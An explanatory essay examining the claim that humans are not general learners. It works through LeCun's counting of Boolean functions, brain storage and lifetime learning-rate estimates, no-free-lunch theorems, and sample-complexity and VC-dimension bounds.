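# Are humans general learners? The space of possible skills and the limits of biological learning

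## What the claim says and four meanings of "general"

A general learner can learn a wide range of tasks, and most people would give humans as an example. Children pick up whichever language surrounds them. Adults learn chess, plumbing and linear algebra, none of which existed when the human brain took its present form. According to one argument, this breadth is an illusion, because possible tasks vastly outnumber those that any brain could store or gather enough examples to learn. On this view, no animal can learn arbitrary tasks, and people are good at learning what they do learn because inherited biology prepared them for it.

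In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then a researcher at Google, describes two old, opposing views of the mind. In the first, which goes back to Aristotle and which John Locke made famous as the blank slate, the mind turns any experience into knowledge and skill. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". In the second, held by evolutionary psychologists following Darwin, the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong.

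The best-known current advocate of the argument is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped create Meta's AI research laboratory. He told a summit in India in February 2026 that "humans are extremely specialised", according to the Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

People are very good at fitting flat shapes into a tray, and most can manage the harder task of loading boxes into the boot of a car. Chollet reports that people are effectively unable to solve the same kind of puzzle in four dimensions, although the rules are similar and a computer program needs only one more coordinate per box. He attributes the difference to perceptual strategies that rely on brain systems evolved for navigating across a surface. People can also do much worse when a goal is reversed. Given a few dots on a page, they quickly find close to the shortest tour through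 all of them, but when asked for the longest tour, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest dot. These results concern how well people perform, which is weaker evidence of a limit on learning than failure after years of practice would be.

### Tasks, rules and biases

To count tasks, we need a model of a task. Theorists model a learning task either as a rule that maps inputs to correct outputs or as a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Chollet's formal definition covers both. Under this definition, a task generates situations, scores the learner's responses, and may change state after each response, as a chessboard does after a move.

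*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the basic vocabulary with the example of someone who has tasted a few papayas and tries to predict from a new one's colour and softness whether it will taste good. If we reduce each feature to yes or no and add fragrance as a third, the whole space of tasks becomes small enough to inspect. A papaya is orange or not, soft or not, and fragrant or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds. A Boolean function gives a yes or no for every combination of yes/no inputs, so here it marks each of the eight kinds as tasty or not tasty. With two options for each kind, there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions, one of which correctly describes which papayas are tasty.

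Suppose the learner tastes two papayas and finds that an orange, soft, odourless one is tasty and an orange, hard, odourless one is not. If the learner treats all 256 rules as equally likely, the two tastings eliminate 192 and leave 64. Of those, 32 make a green, soft, fragrant papaya tasty and 32 do not, so the learner still has no idea how it will taste. The same is true of the other five untasted kinds. When a rule is arbitrary, meaning drawn from all possible rules with no preference for any, known cases carry no information about unknown ones.

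Now suppose a learner considers only rules that depend on a single feature. These six rules (tasty if orange, tasty if not orange, and the same for softness and scent) are her hypothesis class, the set of rules a learner is able to output. The first papaya leaves three candidates: tasty if orange, tasty if soft, and tasty if odourless. The second leaves only "tasty if soft", so after two papayas she has a prediction for all eight kinds. But 250 of the 256 possible rules are outside her hypothesis class. If papayas are in fact tasty when they are soft or fragrant but not both, which fits everything she has tasted, she will never arrive at that rule however many she eats.

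Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same data. A restricted hypothesis class is a severe form of it. In a milder form, the learner ranks the rules and tries the favoured ones first, so it can still reach every rule but takes longer to find the disfavoured ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write that stronger prior assumptions make it easier to learn from further examples but make the learning less flexible. Chollet applies this point to people. He argues that their inherited assumptions are why they can acquire certain skills so efficiently, so we shouldn't think of those assumptions as limits that biology placed on an underlying general ability.

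### Four standards of generality

People who disagree about whether humans are general learners often have different standards in mind.

Under the *unrestricted* standard, a general learner can learn any function. No brain or machine meets this standard. In slides for a machine-learning summer school, Ben-David (2024) presents a theorem showing that for every learning algorithm, there is a perfectly predictable labelling rule on which the trained algorithm does as badly as a coin toss. The theorem assumes that training leaves much of the input space unseen, since a learner that had seen every input could memorize the labels. It is one of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner beats another when performance is averaged over all possible tasks.

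The *in-principle* standard requires the ability to learn anything computable, with no limit on time or memory. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used this standard against LeCun in December 2025. He had in mind a system that could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". A task is computable if some program could produce the right answers. Every task with finitely many inputs, including the papaya example, is computable, because the program can be a table with one line per input. With endless examples and memory, a learner can fill in that table line by line, so it could meet this standard and still acquire very little in a lifetime.

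On the *weighted* standard, a general learner does well across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards, with the total capped at 1. They define the agent's universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weights differ partly because a finite total can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments, and partly because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation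 that fits. For example, nearly everyone expects 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

The resulting rankings look odd at first. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. A program that just tabulates which action brought reward after which observation scores higher, even though it would play chess badly. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K. Legg and Hutter regard much of the human brain as specialised for human sense organs and say that only experiments could show how people would score.

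The *practical* standard is closest to ordinary speech. By this standard, a general learner can acquire, within a lifetime, a wide range of the tasks people meet. Chollet compares this kind of generality to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savannah and can also climb Everest and play basketball, yet they are unfit for almost all of the universe by volume. This kind of generality comes in degrees and makes sense only relative to some range of tasks. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also treats generality as a matter of degree but draws a more generous conclusion. Humans cannot learn everything, but they learn far more than mice do, and Deep Blue could not even play checkers. The page judges generality by how much a creature learns rather than how much it knows, and concedes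 that no mature formal theory of generality supports this test.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) calls this sort of standard circular because it defines generality in human terms and then finds humans general. The objection is fair if the list of tasks is whatever humans already do. It is weaker if the list includes piano-playing or linear algebra, which played no part in the evolution of the brain and which people might have been unable to learn. It still has some force even then, because people invented both and may have invented what suited them.

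### The argument, step by step

The argument runs as follows.

1. The space of possible tasks is immense.
2. A finite learner can cover only a sliver of that space.
3. Biology fixes which sliver.
4. So humans are specialised learners.
5. So a universal learner, one that succeeds on every task in a stated class, is impossible.

LeCun gave a version of steps 1 to 4 in an interview (AI Podcast Clips, *Yann LeCun*). He counted the Boolean functions of a million inputs and compared them with what the visual cortex can compute.

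Step 1 depends on the unrestricted standard. Three features give 256 tasks only if every assignment of "tasty" and "not tasty" counts as a separate task, however patternless, and no assignment matters more than another. Under the weighted standard, the size of the space proves little, because the weights of all environments add up to no more than 1 and the very complex ones share a tiny remainder. Under the practical standard, the relevant tasks are the ones people meet, and counting truth tables doesn't show how many of those there are.

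Step 2 brings in limits on time, memory and data, so it no longer uses the in-principle standard. That makes it hard to refute, but also easy to concede. According to The Decoder, Hassabis himself accepts that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. If Turing's notebook has a hundred pages, it can hold only a vanishing share of all possible texts, but any hundred-page text will fit. Finite storage limits how much a learner can hold and rules out tasks too long to write down, but it does not make one short task easier than another. To show that some short tasks are easier, the advocate needs evidence of inherited wiring or inherited bias. In LeCun's thought experiment, the fibres of an infant's optic nerve are scrambled, and the child never sees as well as others do, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours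 and adjacent points in the scene now arrive far apart. If he is right, wiring matters, but nobody meets scrambled vision in ordinary life. Step 3 counts against humans on the practical standard only if it rules out tasks that somebody might really face.

The word "specialised" in step 4 can change its meaning without anyone noticing. Humans are specialised relative to the space in step 1, but so is every other finite thing. Most listeners will take the sentence to mean that people can learn only the sorts of things their ancestors needed, which is a claim on the practical standard. That claim requires the further premise that the tasks people meet are scattered through the immense space rather than concentrated in the part human learners cover. If they are concentrated there, covering a small fraction of the space may be enough. The papaya-eater's six rules cover only about 2 percent of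 the possibilities, but they are all she needs if the taste of fruit really does depend on one feature.

Step 5 does not depend on step 4, because the specialisation of one species does not limit what other possible learners can do. It rests on steps 1 and 2, applied to all finite learners, or directly on the no-free-lunch theorems. How well these support it depends on the class of tasks. For all functions, the theorems establish step 5. Steps 1 and 2 apply only to learners with limits, so they do not cover the case of all computable tasks with unlimited resources. On the weighted standard, no computer can achieve a perfect score, but the five steps do not rule out a high one. On the practical standard, they do not rule out a learner as broad as a human, or much broader.

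### What a judge of the argument has to decide

The order of these questions matters, because an early answer can make a later question idle.

1. On which standard does the advocate deny that humans are general? If it is the unrestricted one, the denial is correct and applies equally to everything else that learns.
2. How many possible tasks are there, and how many of them could a brain hold?
3. How many examples would a learner need to acquire an arbitrary rule, and could a lifetime supply them?
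4. Does the world set arbitrary tasks? If most real tasks have a pattern that learners can exploit, large numbers in answer to questions 2 and 3 say little about practical generality.
5. Can animals link any cue with any outcome, or do they learn some connections in one trial and others never?
6. Which rules and skills can people learn when experimenters choose ones that no ancestor faced?
7. Does the brain learn with one broad system or with many special ones?
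8. How far can extra time, writing and the help of other people stretch what a single brain can do?
9. Which of these limits, if any, also bind machines?

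## Counting possible tasks and comparing them with what a brain can hold

The papaya-eater had 256 possible rules for three yes/no features. Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so n features have 2^n combinations. Each combination can get a yes or a no regardless of the rest, so each one doubles the number of possible rules. This gives 2^(2^n) rules, which are called Boolean functions.

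| Inputs (n) | Combinations of inputs (2^n) | Boolean functions (2^(2^n)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

Each figure in the last column is the square of the one above it. Checking one function per second, a person would need about 136 years for the five-input functions and 585 billion years for the six-input functions.

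LeCun applies this count to the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. He treats each fibre as either on or off, so the visual cortex receives a million bits, and detecting a particular pattern is a Boolean function of those bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs and 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. In his 2019 interview with AI Podcast Clips, LeCun gave the number of inputs correctly, but then mistakenly gave "two to the one million" as the number of functions too.

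Taken literally, the slip would defeat his argument. If there were only 2^1,000,000 functions, a million bits (125 kilobytes) would be enough to give each one its own code, and current estimates of the brain's capacity are at least hundreds of millions of times higher. With the correct figure, picking out one function takes 2^1,000,000 bits. That number has 301,030 digits and would fill about a hundred densely printed pages. The number of functions is too long to print, because just writing down how many digits it has would take about as many pages.

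### What a brain can store

LeCun said that the visual cortex can compute only a "tiny sliver" of these functions. To see why, suppose a device contains B bits that learning can change, while the rest of it stays fixed. Those bits have 2^B possible settings. Under each setting, the device gives one answer to each input, so it computes exactly one function. Different settings may produce the same function, so the device can compute at most 2^B functions, however long it trains and however good its learning rule is.

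For a device to be capable of every function of n inputs, 2^B must be at least 2^(2^n), so B must be at least 2^n, or one bit for every line of the table. If B is 10^15, the device has enough bits for every function of 49 inputs but not of 50, since 2^49 is about 5.6 × 10^14 and 2^50 is about 1.13 × 10^15. A seven-by-seven grid of black and white squares already has 49 inputs.

The figure of 10^15 comes from counting synapses, the connections between neurons. Most neuroscientists think the strengths of these connections hold memories. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), a preprint on the physics of self-measuring systems, gives the textbook estimates as 8.6 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. We also need to know how many bits one synapse can hold, which depends on how finely the brain can set the synapse's strength.

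Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. In brain tissue from three rats, they looked for places where one nerve fibre makes two synapses onto the same branch of a receiving cell. Both synapses have had the same signals on either side, so the two should match if the brain sets strengths precisely. They compared the bulbs on the receiving side, whose volume tracks the strength of the synapse, in 17 such pairs. The volumes typically varied by only about 8 percent within a pair, although sizes across the whole sample differed by a factor of 60. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, which amounts to 4.7 bits. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the tissue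 with a different method and got 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

Multiplying 10^14 synapses by 5 bits gives 5 × 10^14 bits. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) assumes 7,000 synapses per neuron and gets 2.8 × 10^15 bits. So 10^15 is a round number within the range of current estimates. It is also the top of the range Turing quoted, 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, according to *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018).

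These estimates are shaky. The rat measurements come from a tiny piece of one brain region, and Bartol and colleagues present 26 sizes as a minimum, but an upper limit on storage requires a maximum. The brain can also grow synapses in new places, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the choice of location as a separate form of storage. However, the same paper distinguishes the number of states a synapse can be in from the information a network can safely retrieve, so usable storage may be smaller than a count of states suggests.

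The argument barely depends on B, because each extra input doubles the storage required. The limit is 48 inputs with the lower estimate above and 51 with the higher one. A more generous estimate adds the 20 bits that *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) allows for specifying which of a million nearby neurons a synapse comes from. With 25 bits for each of 10^15 synapses, the limit rises to 54. No plausible change to the neuroscience estimates would bring it near a million.

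The bound still allows an enormous repertoire. The number 2^(10^15) has about 300 trillion digits, and the functions it counts may depend on all million fibres at once. People can recognise a friend's face, for example, which is a function of a million inputs. But the bound rules out a brain that could learn whichever function of those inputs someone chose.

### Why clever machinery doesn't help

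People don't need to memorize the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, because a short procedure generates them all. But most possible tables of that size can't be generated by any procedure much shorter than the table itself.

Claude Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) showed that, for almost all functions, the size of the switching network required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Shannon measured size by the number of relay contacts, the points where a switch opens or closes a path for current. No function of four inputs requires more than 13 contacts, according to an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. For modern logic gates, *Circuit Lower Bounds*, a set of lecture slides by Umans, states that almost every function of n inputs needs a circuit with at least a constant times 2^n/n gates.

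The proof counts the possible circuits. Suppose each gate takes two inputs and computes one of the 16 functions in the second row of the table above. In a circuit with s gates, each gate can take its inputs from the n original inputs or from other gates, so there are at most 16 × (n + s)² ways to set it up. The whole circuit then has at most (16 × (n + s)²)^s possible designs. With 50 inputs and ten trillion gates, there are about 2^(9 × 10^14) designs, but about 2^(1.13 × 10^15) functions. So even if every design computed a different function, circuits of that size could compute only a tiny fraction of the functions. A typical function of 100 inputs needs more than 10^27 gates.

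Neurons are more complicated than logic gates, but the argument holds for any system with a limited number of components and a limited number of ways to set up each one. Unlike the storage bound, it also covers the parts of a brain that learning cannot change. Evolution could not have wired in a solution to a typical function of 100 inputs either, because the solution would not fit in a skull.

Shannon's result applies to almost all functions but doesn't identify them. Umans's slides list 4.5n gates, or 450 gates for 100 inputs, as the best lower bound that anyone had proved for a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Umans notes that researchers believe some of these problems require exponentially many gates, so much of the gap between this bound and Shannon's reflects weak methods of proof. Still, we can't determine from Shannon's count whether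 a task that somebody cares about needs a few hundred gates or an astronomical number.

### What a lifetime can take in

How much a person can learn depends on how fast they take in information, as well as how much they can store. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that information passes through human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist makes ten keystrokes per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. A memory champion studied a shuffled deck for 12.74 seconds and later recalled its order. A deck has about 2^226 possible orders, so the champion took in about 18 bits per second. The rates in the paper range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

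At 10 bits per second, a person taking in information continuously for 100 years would receive about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. The storage proof also applies here, with possible lifetimes of experience in place of possible settings. Identical learners with identical experiences end up knowing the same things, so 3 × 10^10 bits of experience can lead to at most 2^(3 × 10^10) different outcomes. That is enough to cover every function of 34 inputs but not every function of 35. Absorbing the full table for an arbitrary function would take about 29 hours for 20 inputs and nearly 3,500 years for 40.

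Zheng and Meister calculate that the brain can store about 10,000 times as much information as it ever needs to hold, even when that need includes up to 6 × 10^9 bits for the whole genome. If they are right, people run out of time to learn long before they run out of synapses to store what they learn.

It is less clear that 10 bits per second measures *learning*. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how quickly a person can settle the outcome of a given task with a given set of actions. If the typist hits a key slightly harder, that counts as noise because it doesn't change the text. But someone practising the piano may be learning to control how hard they press each key. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have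 much higher rates.

Zheng and Meister consider the objection that the brain unconsciously absorbs a great deal of detail from the images that fall on the eye, and they answer it with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised itself. Edges normally appear at all angles across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a 40-degree range. Narrowing the range that far conveys log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information, so by this estimate a visible change in the brain's wiring required almost no information.

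That reply seems too quick, because the stripes tested only one very simple regularity, which a couple of bits can describe. It doesn't follow that a child who learns to walk, or to tell hundreds of faces apart, takes in as little. In the first version of their paper, Zheng and Meister also conceded that nobody can directly test whether a brain takes in information faster than behaviour can reveal it, since experimenters judge what an animal knows from what it does.

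The dispute hardly matters for the count of functions, though. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 10^9 bits of raw data per second. If the brain kept all of that for a century, it would have enough information to specify any function of 61 inputs, but its storage would fill up well before then. So the true limit on the number of inputs is probably between the mid-30s and the low 50s.

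### Counting sequences of actions

Many tasks require a series of actions rather than a yes or no. With m actions to choose from at each of l steps, there are m^l possible sequences. Planer and Tennie (2025) give an example in *Magnus Enquist et al.'s The Human Evolutionary Transition*, a review of a book on animal and human learning. An animal has to approach its food, peck it and then lick it. If the animal knows ten actions and is equally likely to try any of them, it may need 10³ = 1,000 attempts to find that sequence.

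Ten steps would make 10^10 sequences. At one attempt per second, trying them all would take about 317 years. A systematic searcher would succeed halfway through on average, after about 158 years, which is still longer than a human lifetime.

This limit is of a different kind from the storage bound. A ten-step sequence with ten possible actions at each step fits into ten decimal digits, or about 33 bits, so anyone who can remember a phone number can store it. The difficulty is entirely in finding the right sequence, so it disappears if somebody passes the sequence on.

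The search also takes this long only if the learner gets no sign of progress along the way. If it could tell after each step whether it was right, it would need at most ten tries per step, or 100 in total. One more step would then add at most ten tries, whereas without feedback it would multiply the number of tries by ten. Planer and Tennie describe how animals often benefit from such hints and from inherited biases about what to try. A calculation based on m^l alone therefore gives the worst case, in which the learner has no guidance.

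LeCun has used a similar argument about chess. The Decoder reports that, in the podcast that set off his dispute with Hassabis, he said people are weak at the game because they explore the tree of possible moves slowly and can remember little of it. He is right that people can search little of the tree. If each turn offers 30 legal moves, the next six moves can go 729 million ways, and according to Zheng and Meister even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. But good players ignore nearly all of the tree, and practice has made them better at knowing what to ignore. The size of the tree explains why computers beat them, but it doesn't show that chess is beyond what people can learn.

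### Why the count cannot rank learners

The storage bound's main weakness as an argument about humans is that it holds for every finite device. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and 7,000 synapses. Assuming 5 bits per synapse, we can do the same calculation for the worm as for a person, and add a set of blank computer disks for comparison.

| Device | Changeable bits | Most inputs for which every function could fit |
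|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 3.5 × 10^4 | 15 |
| Human brain | 10^15 | 49 |
| One petabyte of blank disks | 8 × 10^15 | 52 |

The calculation ranks devices by the size of their memory, which may have little to do with the range of tasks they can learn. The disks rank highest, but they can't learn anything without a program. A plain lookup table makes the fullest use of its storage, with exactly one bit for each line. It can hold any function that fits, but it can't supply the answer for a line that nobody has filled in.

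LeCun's comparison, as a share of all functions of a million inputs, separates learners even less. The human share is at most 2^(10^15) divided by 2^(2^1,000,000), or 1 divided by 2 raised to a power with 301,030 digits. The worm's share has the same form, and the powers differ only in about their last sixteen digits. If a share that small makes humans "ridiculously specialized", as LeCun puts it, then worms are specialised to practically the same degree, and a machine with a trillion times the memory of a brain would be too. Anyone who thinks that people can learn more than worms needs another measure to show the difference.

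The count is also a problem because nearly all of the functions it includes are patternless tables. A function of 30 inputs has a table of about a billion bits. If its exact length is L, there are 2^L possible tables. Fewer than 2^(L − 10) computer programs are at least eleven bits shorter than the table, and each program can generate at most one table. So fewer than one table in a thousand has a description even eleven bits shorter than the table itself. For the rest, specifying the function more or less requires listing a billion answers.

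LeCun has a reply to the complaint that nobody would want to learn such things. He said in the 2019 interview that people feel general because they can't imagine the tasks that are beyond them. He compared this to a container of gas. Physicists describe the gas with a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and use "heat" or "entropy" for everything they don't know about the individual molecules. He suggested that the molecules' motion may have strong structure that people are not wired to perceive.

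He may be right about the gas, but the count of functions doesn't support him. Almost all of those functions lack structure for any observer, so a creature with different wiring would be just as unable to learn them from a sample. Better evidence that humans are specialised would be a task with a short description that some other learner picks up easily but people fail to learn after long practice. The number of patternless functions can't show that any such task exists, or how often one comes up in the world.

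## How many examples an arbitrary rule needs

People can often give the right answer for a case they haven't met, which a lookup table can't do. A child who has met a dozen dogs recognises the next one, although it differs from all twelve. So a learner has to predict new cases as well as store the ones it has met, and for an arbitrary rule, predicting is harder than storing.

### The last two papayas

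Suppose the papaya-eater has now tasted six of the eight kinds of papaya and treats every rule as equally likely. Each of the two remaining kinds may be tasty or not, so four of the 256 rules still fit what she has tasted. The table shows how many mistakes she would make with two of her possible guesses under each of those four rules.

| Truth about the two untasted kinds | Mistakes if she guesses that both are tasty | Mistakes if she guesses that only the first is tasty |
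|---|---|---|
| Both are tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 2 |
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 1 |

Each column adds up to four mistakes in eight predictions, or 50 percent. Her other two possible guesses have the same total. She has learned nothing about the last two kinds from tasting the other six.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through the same case with bowls of oatmeal, and add one in which the examples arrive in order. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier breakfasts tasted. A prediction method has to cover seven situations (one before the first breakfast, two before the second and four before the third), so there are 2^7 = 128 methods. The breakfasts themselves have eight possible histories, or sequences of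 tasty and not tasty. Every method gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the last, so across all eight, expecting tomorrow's breakfast to be like today's does as well as expecting the opposite.

### Wolpert's theorems for learning and for search

David Wolpert proved the general result in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, A and B, there are as many true rules for which A makes fewer errors as there are for which B does.

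The theorem has three conditions. It counts errors only on inputs outside the training data, because otherwise a learner could do better just by memorizing its examples. It scores every answer as either right or wrong. It gives every possible rule equal weight.

The scoring condition matters because partial credit rewards hedging. Wolpert (1995) noted that some algorithms do better than others if the penalty is the square of the error. Suppose the true answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A learner that always answers 0.5 is penalized 0.25 each time, while one that answers 0 or 1 averages a penalty of 0.5. But the equal weights matter more, because they make known cases uninformative about unknown ones.

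Wolpert's favourite illustration compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, a scientist with several learning methods holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and chooses the one that best predicts the held-back part. In anti-cross-validation, she chooses the one that predicts it worst. Averaged over all rules, the two procedures do equally well. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) concedes that it is difficult to produce a rule for which anti-cross-validation wins. He adds that scientists argue about almost every other assumption in machine learning, but nobody argues about the one behind cross-validation, and nobody has stated it mathematically.

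Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a separate theorem about search. The learner in the 1996 theorem receives a fixed set of examples and predicts the rest, whereas a searcher chooses which point to try next, sees its value, and tries to find a high one. According to *No Free Lunch Theorems*, an online guide to this literature, the 1997 theorem applies when there are finitely many points and the searcher never tries the same one twice. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning values to the points, every search method does equally well, so a walker looking for summits in fog would find them as fast by heading downhill as by heading uphill.

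The search theorem is relevant to tasks that consist of a sequence of actions. Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for it in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. All the landscapes in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling the values among the points of any landscape must produce another landscape in the set. The earlier ten-step task without feedback meets this condition, because moving the reward to a different sequence gives another equally likely task. So no order of trying sequences beats a systematic search, which takes about five billion attempts on average. Feedback after each step breaks the condition, because sequences with the same correct beginning then score alike, and shuffling the scores would destroy that pattern.

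### Why no learner succeeds on everything

Any learner with too few examples can do badly on some rule that another learner gets right, so poor averages over all rules don't just reflect rules that nobody could learn. The no-free-lunch theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning* shows this for any learning algorithm that answers yes or no and trains on fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs. For each such algorithm, there is a rule and a source of examples such that, with probability at least 1/7, the trained learner gets at least 1/8 of cases wrong. A different learner gets the same task entirely right, such as one that outputs the correct rule whatever examples it sees.

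The proof pairs up rules that the learner can't tell apart.

1. Let m be the number of training examples. Choose 2m inputs and draw the examples from them at random. The m examples cover at most half of these inputs.
2. Consider all 2^(2m) ways of labelling the 2m inputs. Pick an input that the learner has not seen, and pair each labelling with the one that differs from it only there. Both produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer under both. It is right under one and wrong under the other.
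3. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong on half the unseen inputs. Since at least half the inputs are unseen, its average error over all of them is at least 1/4.
4. If the average over labellings is at least 1/4, then there is at least one labelling for which the expected error is at least 1/4.
5. An error rate can't exceed 1. If the learner's error reached 1/8 less than one time in seven, its expected value would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4. So it must reach 1/8 at least one time in seven.

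Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote this theorem out in a form that a computer can check.

The error of 1/8 is this low because the learner may have seen almost half of all inputs. One of the book's exercises extends the result to smaller samples. If there are at least k times as many inputs as examples, some rule gives the learner an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). With a hundred inputs for every example, that is at least 49.5 percent, about the same as tossing a coin.

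The proof holds whatever the learner's memory, speed or design, so it rules out some learning that the storage bound allows. A brain with 10^15 changeable bits can store any function of 49 inputs, but it still has to find out from examples which function it is facing.

### A lifetime of examples

Suppose someone spends her whole life learning a single rule, seeing a new case and its correct answer every second for 16 hours a day. She sees 57,600 examples a day, or about 1.7 × 10^9 in 80 years. The theorem applies when the sample is smaller than half the number of possible inputs. With 31 yes/no features, that half is about 1.07 × 10^9, which is fewer than she has seen, so the theorem doesn't apply. With 32 features it is about 2.15 × 10^9, so with 32 or more features the theorem applies even to all the examples she sees in 80 years.

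With 40 features, there are about 650 possible inputs for every example a learner sees in 80 years of study. For at least one rule, her expected error after those 80 years is at least 49.9 percent.

If she took in ten examples per second, the threshold would rise only from 32 features to 35. Choosing her own examples would let her avoid repeats, but the answers would still carry no information about the cases she hadn't seen. Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second gives a similar threshold, since at that rate a person could learn any function of 34 inputs in a lifetime.

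This settles the question for arbitrary rules, but it doesn't show that people can't learn a particular rule with 40 features, or even a million, because for each rule there is some learner that succeeds.

### How a smaller class makes learning possible

Suppose a papaya has 32 yes/no features and the learner considers only conjunctions, which are rules that list what a tasty papaya must have and must lack, such as "orange and soft and not fragrant". Each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, which gives 3^32 rules. Adding the rule that no papaya is tasty makes about 1.9 × 10^15 in total. The learner picks any of these rules that fits every papaya she has tasted.

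A rule is bad here if it is wrong about more than 1 percent of papayas. A bad rule has at most a 99 percent chance of fitting one random example, and at most a 0.99^m chance of fitting m of them. Even if nearly every rule in the class is bad, the chance that at least one bad rule fits all m examples is at most 1.9 × 10^15 × 0.99^m. This bound falls below 1 percent after about 4,000 examples. At one example per second, she needs a little over an hour to learn a rule that is almost certainly at least 99 percent accurate.

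The same calculation works for LeCun's million optic-nerve fibres. A learner needs at most 110 million examples to learn any conjunction of a million features to the same standard, which would take a little over five years. So few are needed because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so doubling the candidates adds only about 70 examples. But if the learner allows every Boolean function, each extra feature squares the number of candidates.

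The true rule must be in the class, and the test papayas must come from the same source as the ones she learned from.

The number of rules in a class is an imperfect measure of how hard the class is to learn, which matters for an argument that starts by counting tasks. Suppose papayas are tasty when their hardness, measured as a number, is below some threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, yet about 530 examples give the same guarantee as before. *Understanding Machine Learning* credits Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis with discovering the right measure in 1970, the VC dimension, which is named after them. A class of rules "shatters" a set of inputs if it includes a rule for every possible way of labelling them. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

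The threshold rules shatter any single papaya, since some thresholds label it tasty and others don't. They can't shatter two, because no threshold labels the harder one tasty and the softer one not tasty, so their VC dimension is 1. Conjunctions of 32 features have a VC dimension of 32. The class of all functions of 32 features shatters every set of inputs, so its VC dimension is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion.

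Within a shattered set, the learner has the same problem as with the last two papayas, because whatever she has seen, every way of completing the table fits some rule in the class. If a class shatters a set of 2m inputs, no learner can be sure of learning every rule in it from m examples. Some number of examples is enough if the VC dimension is finite, and that number grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, but no number is enough if the dimension is infinite. A class can have an infinite VC dimension even when its rules differ in only one adjustable number. In the book's example, each rule labels points by whether a sine wave is positive or negative there, and the rules differ only in how fast the wave oscillates.

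A class of N rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, so a brain with 10^15 changeable bits has a VC dimension of at most 10^15. If its VC dimension were close to that limit, no learning method could guarantee success on every rule the brain can represent without about 5 × 10^14 examples, roughly 300,000 times as many as a person gets in the lifetime above. So storage capacity can't explain why people generalise well. They must strongly favour some of the rules they could represent over others. This supports the view that human learning depends on bias, but it doesn't show how broad the favoured set is or whether biology fixed it.

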